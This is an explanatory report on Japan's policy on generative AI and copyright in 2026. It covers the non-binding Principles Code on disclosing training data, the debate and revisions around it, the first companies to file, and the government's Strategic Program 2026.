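This argument helps creators more with AI output than with training, because Article 30-4 is itself existing law and allows most of the copying that illustrators object to.

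The Act's other weakness is that its duty to cooperate has little effect on a company that declines. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that the Act is expected to apply to foreign companies as well. In November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group on the Act disclosed that some businesses had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported in *Outline for Revising the AI Act*. The group did not name the businesses or say what the investigations were about, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned copyright.

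The European Union, by contrast, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Japanese illustrators depend on developers to disclose the same information voluntarily.

AI companies disagree about how far Japan should regulate AI. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for the developers of the most advanced models. Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a product is released. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic companies would bear most of the burden if the rules did not cover services run from abroad.

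The working group proposed penalties for companies that ignore a demand for information or an official order, but not for the way they build or use AI. The rules would also cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill on 27 November, at a meeting where Shiozaki, by then a state minister at the Cabinet Office, spoke. The proposals concern cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons such as chemical or nuclear ones, and similarly grave dangers. The working group would leave other problems to existing laws and guidelines. If the Diet passes the bill in that form, the government will be able to penalise an AI company that withholds information about a cyberattack, but it will still only be able to request cooperation on copyright.

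## The Principles Code and the Strategic Program of 2026

By 2025 the agency and the Study Group had explained in some detail when a developer may copy a work for training, but an illustrator still had no dependable way to learn whether a developer had copied her work. The Cabinet Office secretariat responded by asking companies for disclosure in the Principles Code of 25 August 2026. Under this non-binding code, companies that offer generative AI in Japan publicly describe their training data and answer individual questions about it, or explain why they will not.

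### Drafting the code

The Study Group met on 24 October 2025 for the first time in eighteen months, less than three weeks after the Cabinet Office contacted OpenAI about Sora 2. Its members considered a voluntary guideline on transparency, and the secretariat brought them a draft on 12 December, according to the Study Group's minutes (2025). The disclosure and copyright measures in the Cabinet Office's draft drew on the EU's AI Act, and its method came from stewardship codes, which set out how institutional investors should behave as shareholders.

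The secretariat invited comments from 26 December to 26 January and received 2,161, of which 99 came from companies and other organisations. On 21 April the panel heard from newspapers, anti-piracy campaigners, software companies and corporate patent departments, according to the minutes (Study Group, 2026). Two days later it heard from publishers, broadcasters, record companies, the electronics association JEITA and a group of AI companies, according to the minutes of the second hearing (Study Group, 2026).

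On 18 August, members approved a revised text and left the final wording to the chair. The government adopted it a week later, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). The National Diet Library noted that the IP Headquarters published it with sample disclosures and provisional English translations.

### Who is covered, and how comply or explain works

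The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* (2026, official provisional English version) applies to developers, who build generative AI systems and offer them to the public, and to providers, who build such systems into apps and other services for the public. It also covers companies based abroad if people in Japan can use their services.

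Several groups fall outside it:

- researchers who do not offer a service to the public;
- contractors who do only part of the work for a developer or provider;
- companies whose system draws only on one organisation's data and serves that organisation or a limited circle, such as a retailer's chatbot for its own customers;
- companies that serve a single industry with a system very unlikely to infringe, for example one that outputs only statistics.

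At the August meeting, Tatsuhiro Ueno and Yoshiyuki Tamura questioned why the low-risk exemption should apply only to systems for a single industry. The secretariat replied that a wider exemption might let companies avoid the code, contrary to its purpose (Study Group, 2026).

The code uses a comply-or-explain method, under which a business either follows a principle or publicly explains why it does not. A company that accepts the code posts a statement on its website, describes how it carries out each principle and explains any omissions. It then notifies the secretariat and, as a rule, updates the page every year. According to the Cabinet Office's notification form, the secretariat checks that the company is in business and that the page exists, then adds the company to a public list. It does not assess what the company wrote or answer questions from outsiders.

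The code sets some standards for an explanation. A company that has no system for answering requests must give a date by which it expects to have one. If its terms of service restrict disclosure, it must explain why it wrote them that way. A company that shows, with the necessary grounds, that disclosure is technically impossible has given a valid explanation. In August, a member speaking for start-ups asked about small companies, and the secretariat answered that it could hardly accept expense alone as an explanation.

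No official reviews the explanations, so these standards depend on customers, rights holders and journalists to enforce them. The secretariat somewhat weakened that pressure by adding a request that everyone refrain from criticising a company immediately just because it withheld some item.

### The three principles

Under Principle 1, a company publishes a summary covering transparency and protection. For transparency, it describes its model, how it trained the model, and the kinds and sources of data it used, including data for retrieval-augmented generation. It also names its own crawlers and any third-party crawlers it relied on. For protection, it reports whether it respects paywalls and robots.txt, avoids pirate sites, keeps training logs for a time, filters infringing output, marks output with watermarks or similar records of origin, and runs a contact point for complaints.

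The summary need not be very detailed. In the Cabinet Office's sample disclosures for the draft, "Transformer architecture" is enough to describe a model's design, and a company may decline to name a licensing partner because of a confidentiality clause. An illustrator could use such a page to find the name of a crawler and block it, but not to find out whether her own pictures were in the data.

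Under Principle 2, providers answer questions from individual rights holders. A rights holder who is in a legal dispute over a work, or is preparing for one, may ask whether particular web addresses were in the data used for training or testing. The dispute can be a lawsuit, mediation or another out-of-court procedure, and a lawyer may ask on the rights holder's behalf. A provider that built its service on another company's model and cannot answer must name the model's developer.

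Under Principle 3, users can request a similar answer. Someone who generates a picture and then finds a near-identical one online can send the company the picture, the prompt and the web address of the similar work. The answer may help the user decide whether publishing is safe. The user must promise not to use it in litigation or other dispute proceedings. One commenter attacked this condition because an answer might reveal training on pirated copies. Another doubted that the principle was needed, arguing that most people who notice a close resemblance would not publish.

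### A publisher asks about one web address

Suppose a manga publisher finds an advertisement containing an AI-generated drawing that closely resembles a page on the publisher's website. It prepares to sue the advertiser, who says he had never seen the manga. The publisher's lawyer writes to ask the company behind the image generator whether the page's address was in its training data.

To qualify under Principle 2, the lawyer must show that the publisher is preparing legal proceedings, state what the answer is for and promise to use it for nothing else. She must also supply the web address and explain why she is asking about it. The company then searches its records. In the code's example, the company answers about the domain, saying whether its crawler covered the website or a data supplier had taken material from it.

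A "yes" would help the publisher prove reliance, because a court would normally presume it if the model had trained on the manga. The advertiser could still dispute whether the manga was in the data, since a crawler can cover a website without collecting every page. The publisher would also have to prove similarity. A "yes" would not prove that the training was unlawful, since Article 30-4 may have allowed it.

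Even if the company answers "no," the model may have trained on a pirated copy, since popular manga circulate on pirate sites. The company only has to check the addresses it receives, not search its data for the manga, so it would help for the lawyer to list every pirate address she knows.

The company can refuse on several grounds:

- the request lacks one of the required elements;
- the company cannot easily find and check the information;
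- the answer would reveal trade secrets or information about safety or security, although the company should first consider the request sincerely and consult;
- an answer is technically impossible, and the company shows why.

A company may also reject Principle 2 as a whole and publish its reasons. A company that is the opponent in the dispute may take its litigation strategy into account. Companies may charge fees and limit the number of requests, as long as this does not discourage people from asking. For cases where the company refuses, the code refers to the Code of Civil Procedure, which allows the parties to a lawsuit to send each other written questions and courts to order the production of documents.

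### Objections and revisions

The newspaper publishers' association supported the code because, in its experience, none of the remedies in the interim report worked well enough alone. Lawsuits could not keep up with the volume of AI output, and evidence was hard to obtain. Several newspapers had already sued AI companies, and their suits were among the few such cases in Japan. Some crawlers ignored robots.txt or hid their identity, and some AI companies obtained articles through intermediaries. Contracts were rare because a company that can collect articles for free has little reason to pay for them. The association wanted the government to press foreign companies to follow the code, and to move quickly to legislate if they did not.

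CODA, an association that fights piracy of Japanese content abroad, had been negotiating with OpenAI over Sora 2. Its representative compared such talks to a little-league team facing a major-league one. CODA and the newspapers asked that rights holders be able to inquire about a work itself, wherever the company had found it. The secretariat instead added a footnote clarifying that requests cover only the addresses supplied.

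Three publishing associations asked for more than disclosure. They wanted licences to be the rule for commercial training, and they wanted companies to reveal how they check their data for pirated material. They also asked for limits on tools that let users further train a model to imitate a particular artist. The code includes neither a licensing rule nor limits on such tools. Its provision on pirate sites asks companies only to report their efforts to avoid crawling them.

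Business groups objected from the other side. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that a public list of companies and a demand for explanations would make a voluntary code compulsory in practice. It had written in January that companies that obey the law naturally expect no further requirements, even voluntary ones. BSA also called Principles 2 and 3 unworkable, arguing that nobody can trace an output to a single web address because a model stores numerical parameters, not its training data.

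This is a good argument against tracing outputs, but Principle 2 does not require tracing. It concerns a company's records of what it collected, which can exist whether or not the model retains anything. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer who had called for transparency at the Study Group's first meeting in 2023, pressed BSA on whether answering was impossible or only difficult in some cases.

Eleven companies led by the AI developer ABEJA objected mainly to the code's scope. In their joint opinion in January, they pointed out that any company with a chatbot on its website would have to publish a statement about generative AI, even if its business had nothing to do with AI. In their April statement, they added that the EU's AI Act has no equivalent of Principles 2 and 3, and that the code did not match the Hiroshima AI Process.

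Most of the revisions addressed businesses' concerns. The secretariat added the exclusions for contractors, researchers, in-house systems and low-risk industry tools. It stated that the code is not legally binding and does not force companies to disclose trade secrets or information about safety and security. It also added the clause on technical impossibility and removed the reference to the EU's AI Act because it thought the reference could mislead readers of a soft-law text.

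The secretariat did, however, make the draft stricter in one respect by deleting an exception for open-source software, which both businesses and rights holders doubted was justified. As one commenter described it, the exception would have let a company point to the software's licence instead of making its own disclosure.

In its comments of 20 August, BSA welcomed the narrower scope but still wanted Principles 2 and 3 removed. It noted that California's legislature had just dropped a bill that would have required developers to disclose training works on request. It also feared that a line in Principle 1 about not infringing rights in training could be read to mean that lawful training is infringement. It asked for a statement that the agency's reading of Article 30-4 had not changed. The published English text keeps the line and contains no such statement.

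Yosuke Okada, a member who spoke for AI businesses, found the revised text easier to follow. He asked the government not to let it become a hurdle in public tenders or stock exchange listings.

Atsushi Okada doubted that Principle 2 would work, because a company in a dispute, or about to be in one, has little reason to hand over evidence voluntarily, and soft law can't force it to. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which represents corporate users of the patent system, had made the same point in April. The secretariat replied that the AI company would not always be the defendant, and that some companies in foreign lawsuits had disclosed information without a formal order. It added that the government would have to consider legislation if practice proved otherwise.

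The reply is persuasive for a case like the publisher's suit against the advertiser, where the AI company has less to lose, but much weaker for a suit against the AI company itself, where a creator most needs the information.

### The first companies to accept

The secretariat began accepting notifications on 26 October 2026. *Five Companies File under Generative AI Code on First Day* (Kanehiro Akinai, Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reports that ABEJA, Google, SB Intuitions, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs filed that day. OpenAI was not among them. Three of the statements show that a business can file without agreeing to every principle.

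Google described its models, data and crawlers under Principle 1, and mentioned a control that lets website owners keep their content out of training. It rejected Principles 2 and 3, saying they do not fit current technology. It said that a model does not store the original data or addresses, that no reliable mechanism exists for telling outsiders whether a given address was used, and that disclosure could expose trade secrets or safety information. ABEJA also declined, because it does not hold the addresses from which its training data came, and referred people to its public datasets. SB Intuitions agreed to answer rights holders and users as far as it considers reasonable given its records, and set up a request form.

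The manga publisher would therefore get an answer from SB Intuitions but not from Google or ABEJA. In April, the lawyer Kensaku Fukui, a member of the Study Group, worried that large foreign companies would accept the code but use explanations to avoid its substance. Google's filing partly supports his concern, although ABEJA, a Japanese company, made the same choice. SB Intuitions' filing suggests that answering is feasible for at least some developers.

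The Digital Agency is revising its guidance on generative AI for government bodies and has not yet decided whether to include the code's contents. If it does, companies that want government customers would have more reason to comply with the code. BSA and Yosuke Okada had hoped to avoid this kind of link between the code and government business.

### The Strategic Program 2026 and the agency's tasks

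The IP Headquarters adopted the Strategic Program 2026 on 12 June, while the code was still a draft. The program addressed how to pay creators and make their rights easier to enforce, which disclosure alone does not do. The Headquarters also wanted more businesses to use AI, and Japan was still far from the 2025 programme's target of nearly 100% of companies. When Kimi Onoda, the minister for intellectual property strategy, announced the code, she presented it as part of the same effort, arguing that people who feel safe using AI will use it more and that wider use will encourage development.

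The programme gives the agency a part in five tasks on AI, all for the short and medium term, in the IP Headquarters' text:

| Task | Bodies responsible |
|---|---|
| Adopt the Principles Code and create conditions for paying creators | Cabinet Office, the agency, economy ministry |
| Help AI companies and creators exchange information, for example about licences | The agency, economy ministry |
| Update and publicise guidance on intellectual property and AI | Cabinet Office, communications ministry, the agency, economy ministry |
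| Clarify the law on imitated voices, write guidelines and consider legislation | Justice, economy and communications ministries, Cabinet Office, Consumer Affairs Agency, the agency, Patent Office |
| Examine how AI summary services should treat robots.txt | Cabinet Office, Fair Trade Commission, the agency |

The agency has money from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 to study and test the paid supply of works as data. The trials will run for several years in several fields, and the agency hopes others will copy the successful ones. Creators and developers may learn from the trials what a workable voluntary market looks like.

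New legislation looks most likely for voices, because the programme expressly raises the possibility of amending the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. In 2025 the economy ministry explained how that Act applies to the commercial value of a person's likeness and voice. One of its study groups concluded that AI developers and providers can sometimes be liable for infringing publicity rights in a likeness. Even so, people continue to release models trained on a single actor's voice without permission. The first step is guidance on how tort law applies to such imitations, and the ministries will keep discussing whether legislation should follow.

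The IP Headquarters' *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2026: Overview* (2026) sets out the plans for enforcement, mainly under patents and other industrial property. The government intends to strengthen civil remedies so that owners recover their losses and infringers cannot keep their profits. It will also consider a system that lets several owners pool their rights and enforce them together. If the system extends to copyright, it could help with infringement on a scale that individuals cannot pursue, a problem the AI Strategy Council raised in 2023.

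The plan on evidence is directly relevant to Atsushi Okada's doubt. Patent law already allows a court to send a neutral expert to inspect an alleged infringer's premises. The government has so far committed only to studying whether to strengthen such procedures, extend them to copyright and trade secrets, and reach evidence held abroad. Such an inspection might give a copyright owner access to training records that a company had refused to disclose under the code.

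The agency's AI tasks in the programme do not include amending Article 30-4, and the programme cites the March 2024 version of the General Understanding. The agency's work on AI at the end of 2026 therefore consists largely of guidance, the payment trials and the network that connects rights holders with AI companies.

Its task on robots.txt overlaps with a change in industry practice. In April, BSA urged the Study Group to wait for international work on a clearer way for websites to refuse AI training. On 1 November, *Blanket Refusal of AI Training through robots.txt* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had announced support for a common signal. A website owner can put it in robots.txt once instead of addressing each company's crawler separately.
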